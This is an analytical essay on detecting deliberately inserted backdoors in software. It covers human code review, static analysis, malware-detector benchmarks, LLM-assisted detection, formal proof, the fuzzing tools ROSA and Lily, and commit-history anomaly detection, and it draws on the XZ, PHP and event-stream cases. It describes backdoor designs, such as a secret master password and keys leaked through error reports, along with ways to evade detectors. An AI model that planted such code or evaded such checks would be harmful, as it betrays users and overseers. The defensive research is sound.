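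The new patches turned out to be poor but submitted in good faith, and the university said its earlier bug fixes had also been submitted in good faith. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, pointed out that Kroah-Hartman was still describing the university's commits as bad-faith submissions in late April, and asked whether the community owed the researchers an apology. Kroah-Hartman later apologised for yelling at them.

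The rereading is better evidence about ordinary review than the live test is. Maintainers had accepted all 64 faulty commits the first time, and 38 still needed fixing when suspicious colleagues reread them. But a faulty commit isn't necessarily a vulnerability, and one group's patches may not be typical of kernel patches.

### The dispute over consent

The University of Minnesota researchers did not ask anyone's permission because, as they explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), maintainers who knew about the study would have looked for the patches. They also ran the experiment before consulting the university's ethics committee, which they did only after outside researchers objected in late 2020. The committee ruled that the work was not research on human subjects. Wu and Lu defended that view on the grounds that they were studying a process and collected no personal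 information.

The conference's programme committee later found that the ethics committee had received too little detail about the experiment and that the study had violated the autonomy of people affected by it. It also thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have produced equal or better evidence with less potential for harm. The researchers withdrew the paper on 26 April 2021, before the programme committee could vote on retracting it.

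The advisory board was also concerned about the wasted time. The reviewer of patch 3 had tried to teach the sender, who seemed to be an inexperienced contributor but knew that the patch was bad.

Some of LWN's readers thought the outrage excessive. One compared the test to the fake phishing emails that employers send their staff. Another replied that senior managers authorise those exercises and that employees have normally agreed to monitoring in the terms for using work systems. This suggests that a company or project could run such a test fairly by agreeing to it in advance without telling individual reviewers when it will happen. The test would still surprise them, which matters because a warning changes how people review.

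### Controlled experiments

*Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which 150 developers reviewed code containing two vulnerabilities. One involved MD5, an outdated cryptographic algorithm, and the other was in code that handled sensitive user information. Some developers received instructions to focus on security, and some of these also received checklists. The others received no security instructions.

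Of the 150 participants, 53% found the MD5 flaw and 37% found the other. Ninety-two people (61%) found at least one, so only 43 found both. Some participants had security instructions, so these percentages overstate what an unprompted reviewer would find.

Developers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. This figure comes from a statistical model and probably refers to odds, in which case a reviewer with a 30% chance of finding a flaw would have about a 77% chance if told to focus on security. One participant admitted concentrating on the code's structure and readability instead of its security.

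*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment with a similar result. Several developers missed a well-known vulnerability that was easy to detect. When the researchers told other developers that the change contained a vulnerability, a significant portion of them found it. It seems that many reviewers know enough to recognise such a flaw but are not looking for one.

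Both experiments used simple flaws, and neither tested an author who was trying to deceive, so a disguised vulnerability should be harder to see. But a project's regular reviewers know their code better than volunteers who have just been given it, and that knowledge let Carpenter spot the returned line in the network code.

### A baseline for automated tools

When kernel developers discussed the affair in September 2021, Ted Ts'o, who sits on the advisory board, said that the researchers "weren't smart" about how they had tried to add bugs. He saw better tools as the only defence against cleverer attackers. Even an imperfect tool can improve on human review, because people miss a large share of flaws even when nobody is deceiving them.

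A fair comparison between human reviewers and a tool would give both the same changes and the same instructions. The 56.6% and 53% figures are not scores that a tool has to beat, because the first is for accidental memory errors in Linux and the second is for one simple flaw shown to volunteers. A tool that finds 60% of some other set of flaws may be better or worse than a person. If researchers tell a reviewer model to look for vulnerabilities but don't tell the human reviewers, part of any advantage the model has will come from the instruction.

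A team that already has human reviewers also needs to know whether the tool finds flaws that those reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch half of all planted flaws and a tool catches 40%. If their misses are independent, the reviewers and the tool together catch 70%. If the tool finds only flaws that the reviewers would have found, the total stays at 50%. Results from Sashiko, an automated reviewer that finds kernel bugs people have missed, are therefore more useful than a detection rate alone.

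False alarms are harder to compare because a catch rate is calculated only from flawed patches, not from the harmless ones that reviewers reject. The rereading of the university's commits gives a rough idea of how often suspicion falls on harmless code. If the developers had removed all 435 commits, only about 15% of the removals would have removed faulty code, and as far as anyone knows, none would have stopped an attack.

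None of these studies measures how often human reviewers catch a vulnerability inserted by a trusted developer. Wu and Lu's attackers were outsiders, and the participants in the experiments had no working relationship with the code's author. Reviewers probably miss more when the attacker is a respected colleague who knows which parts of the code others understand poorly. A tool that ignores who wrote the code could therefore help more against an insider than a test with strangers' patches suggests.

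## What can static analysis find in a deliberately malicious change?

Static analysis covers every line of a change, including code that runs only when someone supplies a secret trigger. But a tool can only distinguish malicious code from ordinary code if it has some description of what malicious code does. Developers can supply a list of known bad patterns, have the tool trace where sensitive data goes, or have it compare what the program can do before and after the change.

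### One change, three techniques

Suppose an online shop's software includes an error reporter. When an order fails, the reporter sends the error message and the program's version number to an outside logging service. A developer commits a change that makes the reporter also read the file that holds the shop's secret keys and attach its contents to every report. In the commit message, the developer writes that the extra detail will help with debugging.

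**Pattern matching**, the simplest technique, reports every place where the code fits a rule describing a piece of text or a code structure. A rule for "opens a file of secret keys" would flag the new commit, but also a harmless commit to the payment code, which has to open the same file to log in to the bank. A rule for "sends data over the network" would not help, because the reporter already did that and the line responsible isn't in the diff.

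**Taint analysis** traces sensitive data from where it enters a program to where it can leave. The team lists the entry points, called sources, such as a key file, a customer database or a file of model weights. It also lists the exit points, called sinks, such as a network connection. The analyser marks everything read from a source as tainted and follows it through the code. A variable copied from a tainted one is also tainted, as is anything a function computes from tainted data and returns. When tainted data reaches a sink, the analyser reports the whole path.

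In the example, the path runs from the key file to the report to the logging service. The tool must analyse the whole program with the change applied to find this path, because the sink is in old code. The payment code produces the same kind of path when it sends a key to the bank, so the team must record an exception for it. An honest developer could also create such a path by attaching the shop's settings to error reports and forgetting that they include a key. That code may be identical to the malicious version, but the team would want to stop it anyway.

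**Capability comparison** looks at what each part of a program can do, without considering individual pieces of data. *NodeShield* (2025), a tool for JavaScript programs, sorts capabilities into seven groups, including network access, cryptography and running code generated on the fly. *What's in a Package?* (2024) describes, in earlier research on Java, one way to list a program's capabilities without running it. The standard library functions that provide each capability are labelled, then a tool maps which functions call which others and checks whether the code can reach a labelled one. Comparing the results for the old and new versions shows which capabilities the change has added.

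The result depends on how finely the tool divides the program. The shop's software could already read files and use the network before the commit, so comparing the whole program's capabilities shows no difference. The error reporter could previously use the network but not read files, and now it can do both, so comparing individual components would flag the commit. Comparing components would also flag a harmless commit that attached the last few lines of a log, because the list of capabilities doesn't record which file the reporter reads.

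*GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) measured how much it helps to list permitted capabilities separately for each package. The study planted five kinds of malicious behaviour, modelled on real attacks, in packages used by five large Go programs. Its tool monitors programs as they run, but the same choice between package and application lists arises in static analysis. The tool identified the malicious package in 98% of cases with a separate list for each package, and in 32% with one list for the whole application.

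They also argue that a new capability is a meaningful warning, because earlier studies found that programs' use of system functions changes little between versions. The median package in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, used only three capabilities.

A package may also gain a capability that a particular application never uses. *Preflight* (2026) limits its comparison to the functions that the application calls, so the same update can pass for one application and fail for another.

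### What no analyser can decide

There is a mathematical limit on how reliably any analyser can separate malicious commits from harmless ones. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if the answer to a question about a program's behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer that question correctly for every possible program.

No analyser can correctly answer, for every program, the question "does this program ever send out the keys?" Suppose one could. Take any program Q that has no access to the keys, and write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, sends out the keys. The new program sends out the keys exactly when Q finishes, so the analyser could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

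Every analyser raises some false alarms, misses some cases or sometimes gives no answer. Cesarano and colleagues report that an analyser listing a program's capabilities may include one that the program contains but never uses, and may miss one if the program chooses which function to call only as it runs. Ganz and colleagues say that backdoor detection can never be solved completely.

Rice's theorem limits what an analyser can determine across all possible programs, but a team can refuse code that its analyser can't handle. If the analyser cannot tell where some data goes, the reviewer can ask the author to write the code more plainly.

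A more practical limit is that static analysis only checks rules somebody has thought of. The PHP backdoor was valid code that broke none of them, and the same would be true of a login routine that accepted one secret password for every account. That routine would not send sensitive data out of the program or gain any new capability. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly notes that accidental logic bugs violate implicit rules about how the software should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

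Capability comparison also misses disguised vulnerabilities. A weakened input check, for example, gives the program no new ability until an attacker exploits it. Both *GoLeash* and *Preflight* leave such flaws to other tools. An ordinary bug-finding analyser may catch them.

### Measured rates

The largest comparison of tools for finding malicious code covers npm packages. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. The table shows six of them, with false-alarm rates calculated from the study's precision figures and package counts.

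| Tool | What it flags | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Any use of 56 sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| OSSGadget | Text that fits a list of suspicious patterns | 91.6% | 79.3% |
| GuardDog | Suspicious patterns and data flows, except known harmless ones | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Narrowly defined data flows | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Code that a language model judges malicious | 44.4% | 0.7% |
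| IntelGuard | Code that a language model judges malicious after seeing similar known attacks | 93.8% | 1.5% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the spread among the tools to the difference between what code can do and what it is meant to do. Harmless and malicious packages call the same system functions, so a tool that flags every sensitive call catches nearly all the malware but raises too many false alarms to be of much use. Packj wrongly flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless packages. OSSGadget even matched the names of download commands in comments and instruction files. GENIE requires much stricter evidence and misses more than half of the malware.

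GuardDog's good balance has been credited to taint analysis, but its score is weak evidence for taint analysis in general. Two of its 22 rules produced over 90% of its detections, one for scripts that run during installation and one for suspicious web addresses. Those rules mostly match patterns common in npm malware.

Comparing types of attack gives better evidence. The tools' average detection rate was 40.0% for collecting data, 72.2% for sending it out, and 85.4% when a package did both. Reading a computer's name and contacting a server are each ambiguous, but sending that name to the server is much more suspicious, which is the idea behind taint analysis. Stolen login details were still hard to detect because legitimate login libraries handle them with the same functions.

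### Why these rates say little about insiders

The malware in this test was crude. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious packages made no attempt to hide what they did, which they attribute to npm's lack of a mandatory scan before publication. About 72% ran their code through installation scripts, and 21% had no malicious JavaScript, only a command in the package's settings file. A trusted developer's change to the error reporter would be a few lines in a large, otherwise working program, so GuardDog's two most productive rules would have little to match.

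The data may also favour GuardDog and OSSGadget, because the three experts who confirmed that each package was malicious looked mainly at places those tools had flagged. The experts were more likely to discard a package as mislabelled if both tools had missed its harmful part, though they did keep 68 packages in which neither tool had found anything.

A detector trained on examples of malware may miss more malicious code when that code looks ordinary. A version of one such detector, SAP, caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. The attackers' code had become shorter and simpler, not more sophisticated, so it looked more like harmless code. A careful insider's commit would resemble harmless code even more closely, so such a detector would probably do worse on it.

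### False alarms in daily use

Almost half the packages in that test were malicious, whereas hardly any are in a working registry. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that scanned 91,949 packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python, over 37 days. Tuned to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms each day. At GuardDog's false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it would have raised about 60 false alarms a day, and only around 4% of the packages it flagged would have been malicious.

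A company that uses fewer packages can use a more sensitive setting without getting too many false alarms. In a second trial, the same detector watched 1,596 packages used by a large software firm. Even at a setting of 10%, the security team had only 1.24 false alarms a day to examine. A team reviewing changes to its own most sensitive code could also use such a setting.

In another scan of PyPI, *MalGuard* (2025) reports that its detector flagged 144 of 64,348 new packages. Of the 144, 113 were malicious, a precision of 78%. Most of the 31 false alarms were test demos that harmlessly contacted websites or started other programs. As in any live scan, the detection rate is unknown.

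Other systems have much higher false-alarm rates. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites rates of 15% to 30% for existing PyPI detectors, and more than 4,000 false alerts a week for analysts to inspect. Some organisations respond by turning the tools off or loosening their settings.

### Using static analysis to direct a language model

A language model can read the code around a suspicious call and judge whether the call makes sense there, but it may overlook a few bad lines in a large program. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses static analysis to choose which code the model reads.

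The system turns a Python package into a graph whose nodes are functions, classes and modules and whose links show which parts call or depend on others. It marks each node with the sensitive-behaviour rules its code matches. A small neural network, trained on packages labelled only as malicious or harmless, then scores the graph. The system tests which parts of the graph most influence that score, picks the 20 most suspicious links, and passes the code they connect to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

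| Measure | GPT-4o alone | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, all packages | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Detection rate, large packages | 67.3% | 87.2% |

On small packages the detection rate rose only from 97.4% to 99.3%, so most of the benefit came from keeping irrelevant code out of the model's input. The small neural network alone classified 92.2% of packages correctly, GPT-4o alone 90.4%, and the combination 95.6%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may handle large packages better on their own, though Gao and colleagues also saw gains with two newer models.

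These tests again used known malicious packages. For an insider's commit, the diff already shows which lines changed, so the graph would be more useful for finding the old code that those lines interact with. The model also cannot analyze code that the graph stage leaves out.

The same problem affects a cheaper arrangement that Guo and colleagues recommend. GuardDog screens each package in about 2.6 seconds, and a language model checks only the packages it flags, so the model never sees an attack that GuardDog missed. They present this as a way to limit the cost of their most accurate combination, which caught 97.2% of the malware. But that combination flags a package if either of its two tools does, whereas the cheaper arrangement requires both to agree. Requiring agreement between GuardDog and IntelGuard caught 86.3% of the malware, less than either tool caught alone, although precision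 rose to 99.5%.

SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, so the difference between them shows how much depends on the evidence a model receives. SocketAI, which Guo and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, prompted the model to challenge its own suspicions and read at most 20 files per package. IntelGuard gave the model similar cases from a collection based on more than 8,000 reports of past attacks. Those cases help with attacks that resemble earlier ones, but a backdoor written for one company's login system may have no useful precedent.

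### Formal proof

The strongest static check is formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but still allows proofs about individual programs. Until recently, cost was the obstacle. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries.

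The proofs started from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, but Claude had to prove that no input could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the program must exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs cover 239 library entry points, compiled for a chip design called RISC-V and running one thread at a time in a simplified model of Linux.

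A language model wrote the proof, but a separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verified each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in the library libexpat. If an insider planted such a flaw in code covered by the proof, nobody could complete a valid proof for the new version.

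The altered error reporter would pass, however, because it attaches the keys without crashing, and a proof rules out only violations of the stated property. To stop the commit, the team would have to require a proof that nothing in the key file can affect what the reporter sends. Similarly, a proof that login succeeds only with the account's own password would rule out a secret master password, even if no rule-writer had ever seen that kind of backdoor.

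As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to writing the specification and choosing its assumptions. Proofs can be more ambitious than showing the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Many programs, including most online shops, have no such standard to be checked against.

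A proof also relies on the software around it. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* examines another version of zlib, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for checking proofs. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs exposed no memory errors in the program's own code but revealed two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

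Proving properties of the compiled program removes the need to trust the build process, because the proof must also cover any code that a malicious build script adds during compilation, as happened with XZ Utils. This protects users only if they run the same compiled program, and most PCs and servers use x86 chips instead of RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof of the complete behaviour of an x86 program running on Linux, which he believes is the first to be published.

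A trusted developer might still be able to change the specification. If they deleted the requirement about the key file, the altered reporter would pass with a valid proof, so the specification needs the same protection as tests and CI settings.

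## Can running the program or studying its commit history reveal an insertion?

A static analyser is unlikely to have a rule against a login routine that accepts one secret password for every account, but anyone who types that password can see that something is wrong. The commit that added the routine also records who made the change, when, and how they described it. Some detectors therefore run the program, and others study its commit history.

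To detect a backdoor by running a program, a tester has to find the trigger and then recognise that the response is abnormal. Fuzzers can often find the trigger. Guessing a nine-letter password at random would take far too long, but AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, can split the program's password check into single-character comparisons and keep any input that gets one more character right.

Recognising the response is harder, because fuzzers normally report crashes and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one. Kokkonis and colleagues instead look at system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, uses the network or starts another program. They argue that a backdoor has to make such calls to do anything meaningful outside the program.

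### Comparing similar inputs

The first tool, ROSA, audits a single version of a program. It fuzzes the program for one minute, which is usually too short to find a secret trigger, and keeps the inputs as examples of ordinary use. It then fuzzes for hours and pairs each new input with the example that ran the most similar code. If the two inputs lead to different types of system call, ROSA reports them. In the altered version of sudo, for instance, most wrong passwords produce an error message, but the secret one runs a command.

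Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, seven real and ten planted for research. It found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, after an average of about an hour and a half. A person had to check about seven suspicious inputs per run, at roughly two minutes each. STRINGER, an older static tool that looks for suspicious fixed text, found only four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

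In all 24 runs where ROSA missed a backdoor, the fuzzer had never triggered it. Thirteen of those runs were on a Belkin router's software. ROSA missed that backdoor in all ten runs with standard starting inputs, but found it in seven of ten further runs after the researchers supplied more suitable inputs.

ROSA suits a one-off audit, but CI usually allows about ten minutes for fuzzing, and developers would soon ignore a tool that raised several false alarms per commit.

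### Comparing two versions

Lily, the newer tool from Kokkonis and colleagues, checks a change instead of a whole program. It needs the old version, the new version and a collection of inputs saved while fuzzing earlier versions. It works in three steps:

1. Lily runs the saved inputs on the new version and records which types of system call each one causes. These sets of calls define the new version's normal behaviour.
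2. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes, looking for inputs that cause a set of calls outside the normal ones.
3. It runs each such input on the old version. If the old version does not make the same set of calls, Lily reports the input.

Both comparisons remove false alarms. Suppose an honest commit makes a server write a log entry for every request. The saved inputs now cause the extra call too, so Lily counts it as normal. Or suppose the server has always reacted oddly to one rare, malformed request, which the fuzzer first finds now. The old version reacts the same way, so the change did not cause the reaction.

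For example, attackers added a backdoor to the file server vsFTPd in 2011. When run on the altered release, Lily's fuzzer eventually produced a username containing ":)". The server responded by opening a network connection and starting a shell, a program that carries out whatever commands it receives. None of the saved inputs had caused that combination of calls, and the previous release did not make those calls when given the same username.

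Lily then identified which changed lines had run and which of those had made the unusual calls. The diff between the two releases covered 1,407 lines in five files, but Lily's report contained only seven lines from one file. Those seven lines are enough to show a reviewer that the server gives control to anyone who connects. Lily can compare packages as easily as commits, which matters here because this backdoor was only in the release package.

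### How well Lily did

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 open-source programs. They took 432 harmless commits from the 12 programs with a public history, and 50 harmless release updates based on versions that Debian and Ubuntu had shipped. They prepared 13 backdoored commits and 50 backdoored releases. They ran Lily on every change 20 times, for ten minutes each time.

| Measure | Commits | Releases |
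|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% (233 of 260 runs) | 83% (828 of 1,000 runs) |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% (17 of 8,640 runs) | 4.3% (43 of 1,000 runs) |
| False-alarm rate if Lily checks only that the behaviour is new | 10% | 58% |
| False-alarm rate if Lily checks only that the behaviour is unusual | 14% | 20% |

Lily detected each of the 63 backdoored changes in at least one run. Most of its misses on releases came from three programs, ProFTPD, libpng and libsndfile. Their older versions had poor fuzzing harnesses, the small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into the code under test. On the other ten programs, Lily detected the backdoor in 96% of release runs.

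Most of the false alarms also came from a few changes. Two updates to libsndfile set off an alarm in every run and account for 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. Four large merges in PHP account for 12 of the 17 false alarms on commits. Running Lily again would not clear the libsndfile alarms, but a reviewer would have to dismiss each of them only once.

If one commit in 10,000 were malicious, Lily would raise about 20 false alarms for every malicious commit it checked. That precision is low, but a busy project could tolerate it. In the release tests, reports for each program averaged at most 12 lines, even when the two versions differed by two million lines.

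### What Lily cannot see

The 90% detection rate applies to backdoors that a fuzzer can reach. All 13 in the commit test were reachable, since Lily found each of them at least once. But in 337 ordinary commits that changed code, fuzzing covered an average of only about 32% of the relevant lines. A backdoor in the remaining code would not run, so Lily could not detect it. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the harnesses and report that modern ones typically reach nearly all the code in such commits. Fuzzing for up to an hour instead of ten minutes improved detection only slightly.

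Only three of the 13 backdoors came from real attacks. A researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted most of the others, which makes it less likely that they were designed to suit the tool. But they were written for a benchmark, and a real attacker would have more reason to hide a backdoor well.

The researchers left out XZ Utils because a fuzzer cannot guess the private key that its backdoor requires. Lily would therefore almost certainly have missed the best-documented attack by a trusted developer. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest that code a fuzzer never enters could itself be suspicious, since many projects publish reports of which lines their fuzzing reaches. That might help in a well-tested project, but with average coverage of 32%, unreached code is too common to be strong evidence of an insertion.

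Lily also misses harmful behaviour that has no trigger. The altered error reporter in the online shop sends the secret keys whenever an order fails. If the saved inputs include a failed order, Lily will treat sending the keys as part of the new version's normal behaviour. Some static tools compare what each component can do before and after a change, which would be a better check for this kind of exfiltration.

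An insertion that sabotages results may not change the program's system calls. A scoring script that miscounts answers opens and writes the same files as a correct one. A disguised vulnerability also causes nothing unusual until someone exploits it. Kokkonis and colleagues leave deliberate bugs to ordinary fuzzing and other established tools.

Like some other tools, Lily ignores who wrote the code, so it treats a patient insider's commits like anyone else's. Splitting an attack over several commits doesn't necessarily help the attacker. The PHP attackers added a backdoor, then restored it after a revert removed it. When the researchers replayed this sequence, Lily detected both additions in 80% of runs and raised no alarm at the removal.

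A maintainer may be able to bypass the check in other ways, such as by skipping CI for a particular commit. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore propose that the hosting platform run Lily as an independent service and notify everyone involved in the project.

The saved inputs need protection too. When the researchers contaminated them to imitate an attack on the tool, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode, which discards any saved input that the two versions handle differently, restored detection to 90% and 84% but raised the false-alarm rate to 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases. The researchers suggest using the stricter mode on a random sample of changes.

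Lily compares versions, so it will not find a backdoor that was already there when a project started using Lily. A project would need to run a ROSA audit first.

### Rules for unusual commits

A project's history is available even for code that no fuzzer can reach. It may also provide some evidence of intent. Software companies agreed again, at the meeting recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), that a single commit rarely reveals intent.

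*Anomalicious* describes a tool that uses only this kind of information and never the code itself. It checks each commit against seven rules. Some concern whether the change touches sensitive files such as build settings, differs greatly in size from the project's or author's average, or is linked to rejected pull requests. Others concern the author's relationship to the files, such as whether they have edited them before. One concerns whether the author is trusted, which depends on factors such as account age and number of commits. The tool flags a commit if it breaks a large enough share of the rules.

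The commit that added the malicious dependency to event-stream broke a third of the detection tool's rules. It changed two sensitive files, and it modified three files when the author's average was 1.31. The tool rated the author as trusted but still flagged the commit.

In a test on 15 infected repositories, the tool found the malicious commit in eight. Thirteen contained Octopus Scanner, malware that copies itself into developers' projects without their knowledge, so the developers did not insert it deliberately. The other two were event-stream, which the tool caught, and minimap, the text-editor package with the advertising pop-ups, which it missed. The tool rated the developers behind all seven missed commits as trusted.

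In a test on 100 npm projects with no known malicious commits, the tool flagged fewer than 1% of commits in 56 projects and fewer than 5% in 99. These low rates should not be combined with the detection result, because the two tests used different thresholds. In the npm test, the tool flagged a commit only if it broke half the rules, and at that threshold it would have missed event-stream. The malware test required only a third.

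A patient insider would pass most of these rules. The settings treated a contributor as new for only seven days, whereas Jia Tan worked on XZ for two years. After that long, an insider has edited most of the relevant files and made so many commits that a large change looks ordinary. The sensitive-files rule would still apply, but maintainers often edit build settings. In the web framework Angular.js, most of the 34 commits the tool flagged were routine changes to development tools.

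### Collaboration graphs

Hand-written rules cover only patterns someone has thought of. Ganz and colleagues instead trained a neural network to model normal development. They turned each project's history into a graph whose nodes are developers, commits, branches, files and functions. Links show, for example, who made a commit and which files it changed. The nodes and links also include details such as the time of a commit, the words of its message and the complexity of the functions it touched.

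The network converts each node and its surroundings into a list of numbers, which gives the node a position in an abstract space. Training moves ordinary nodes towards a central point and pushes artificial anomalies away from it. The researchers made the anomalies by copying real commits and giving them the wrong author, time, message or other details. A node's suspicion score is its distance from the centre:

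score(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖

Here φ(x) is the position of node x and c is the centre. The tool flags commits whose scores are unusually high.

The PHP attack shows how such a network can detect an impostor from a developer's habits, which are harder to copy than a name. The malicious commit appeared at about six in the morning, while the real maintainer had made his previous 20 commits to the main branch after six in the evening.

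Ganz and colleagues trained their tool on 90 repositories and tested it on 19 others with known malicious commits. It found 15 of the 19, or 78.9%. A reconstruction of the rule-based tool found five in the same test. In *Can You Trust the Commit?*, Shree warns against comparing the 78.9% with the rule-based tool's original result of eight in 15, because the test sets were different.

Octopus Scanner was again the malware in eleven of the 19 repositories, and the graph tool found all eleven. Six of those eleven had only one commit, so there was no harmless commit to confuse with the malicious one. The other eight repositories are more relevant to insider attacks.

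| Repository | Who added the malicious code | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | An impostor using maintainers' names | Yes |
| Gentoo | Intruders | Yes |
| Gentoo's copy of systemd | Intruders | Yes |
| event-stream | A maintainer who had recently taken over | Yes |
| minimap | Its maintainer | No |
| The Great Suspender | Its maintainer | No |
| node-ipc | Its owner | No |
| colors.js | Its owner | No |

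The tool found every insertion by an intruder or a recent arrival and missed all four by people who already controlled the project. Ganz and colleagues say the network missed two of these, minimap and The Great Suspender, because the maintainer planted the code and so little about the author appeared suspicious. Eight cases are too few to establish a rate, but we would expect this pattern from a tool that looks for departures from habit.

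An older statistical tool caught the minimap commit because the commit changed scripts and style sheets together, which rarely happened in that project. But the tool also flagged 15% of minimap's harmless commits.

The graph tool's false-alarm rate is less certain than its detection rate. Ganz and colleagues give 0.7%, weighted by the number of commits in each repository, but weighting their listed rates for the 19 repositories the same way gives about 2.3%. The simple average is higher, at 10.75%, because the tool flagged at least half of the harmless commits in three small projects. It flagged 8.25% of the harmless commits in the PHP sample.

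They suggest using the tool to choose which commits to review closely, and they estimate when this would save money. In their example, reviewing a commit costs $50 and missing a backdoor costs about $1,400, which is very low for widely used software. By their formula, reviewing every commit would be cheaper if a missed backdoor costs more than about $80,000. That calculation assumes that reviewers catch every backdoor they read, and evidence from the Linux kernel suggests that they don't.

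### Does the message match the code?

The PHP attackers described their backdoor as a typo fix. A tool that compared the description with the diff might have detected that the commit did much more. The graph tool attempts this comparison, but false messages were the type of artificial anomaly it recognised least accurately, at 65%.

Language models are better suited to the task because they can read both the message and the code. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 52,127 pairs of messages and diffs. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 had altered the message in about 20,000 of the pairs so that it no longer matched the code. Some altered messages named the wrong file or described a removal as an addition. Others left out part of the change or gave a false purpose.

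Zhang and colleagues report that the models detected 86% of the mismatches on average and wrongly flagged 36% of the matching messages, but they seem to have swapped the two groups. In their breakdown by type, the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, detected between 16% and 32% of each kind of mismatch, so its overall rate cannot be the 88% they report. Recalculating from the breakdown gives an average detection rate of about 64% and a false-alarm rate of about 14%.

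The models did worst on messages that gave a false purpose, catching an average of 47%. In one example, a commit removed a debugging line because it had caused a bug, but the altered message gave improved monitoring as the reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B accepted the false explanation under all four prompting methods, because the message described the edit correctly. Messages that left out part of a change are closer to a hidden insertion. The models caught about 64% of these, but the benchmark contained only 176 of them.

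Newer models would probably score higher, but real projects would also be harder, because Zhang and colleagues had removed more than a third of the original commits when Claude's description of the code did not match the developer's message. Some of those messages were probably just vague. The researchers cite a study of more than 23,000 projects in which 14% of commit messages were blank, so a tool that flagged every poor description would flag commits constantly.

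A patient insider can also write a commit message that accurately describes the change. The message on the event-stream commit was "add flat map", and the commit did add the package flatmap-stream. Comparing the message with the diff would have revealed no contradiction, because the malicious code was in flatmap-stream, although Zhang and colleagues use event-stream as an example of a misleading message. The shop developer who attached secret keys to error reports also described the edit accurately but misled about its purpose, which is the kind of mismatch that models have the most trouble detecting.

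Checking commit messages is still worthwhile against a careless attacker or a small addition hidden in a large commit. It can show that a change needs a better explanation, which a reviewer can reasonably ask of an honest developer too.

### Looking for the insider before the insertion

Even if a patient insider's commits look normal, the way they gained power over the project may look unusual. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) searched the histories of XZ and 19 similar projects for people who had risen unusually fast. The data covered 1,996 people who had opened pull requests.

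In one search, Nealon found 40 contributors who had merged their own pull requests without review. Nealon then kept only those who had started doing so within two years of their first commit and had joined the project in the past four years. Removing a few records with inconsistent dates left four people, including Jia Tan, who had first merged without review after ten months and had done so 24 times in all.

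A second search was for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits and had been present for less than 20% of its history. With the same limit on joining date, it also found four people. One was Tan, who had written 17.4% of XZ's commits during 12.5% of its history.

The other people on both lists appeared to be legitimate. One had merged 43 of their own pull requests, starting only two months after their first commit. That looks more suspicious than Tan's record, but they had taken over the project after meeting the previous maintainer in person. Nealon chose the limits knowing that Tan was the attacker, so the short lists do not show how well the searches would find another attacker. An employee who had worked on a project for ten years before turning malicious would not appear on either list.

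After the attack was discovered, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of it in Tan's behaviour in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*. Tan changed an average of 131.5 lines per file, compared with 46.6 for Lasse Collin, the original maintainer. Tan also committed the backdoor at unusual hours, but had submitted harmless code at unusual hours too, and Welsh and colleagues accept that the timing alone might not have stood out.

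They also sorted Tan's writing on GitHub into two styles and suggested that two people may have used the account. This is weak evidence, because the sorting method will divide even one person's writing when set to produce two groups.

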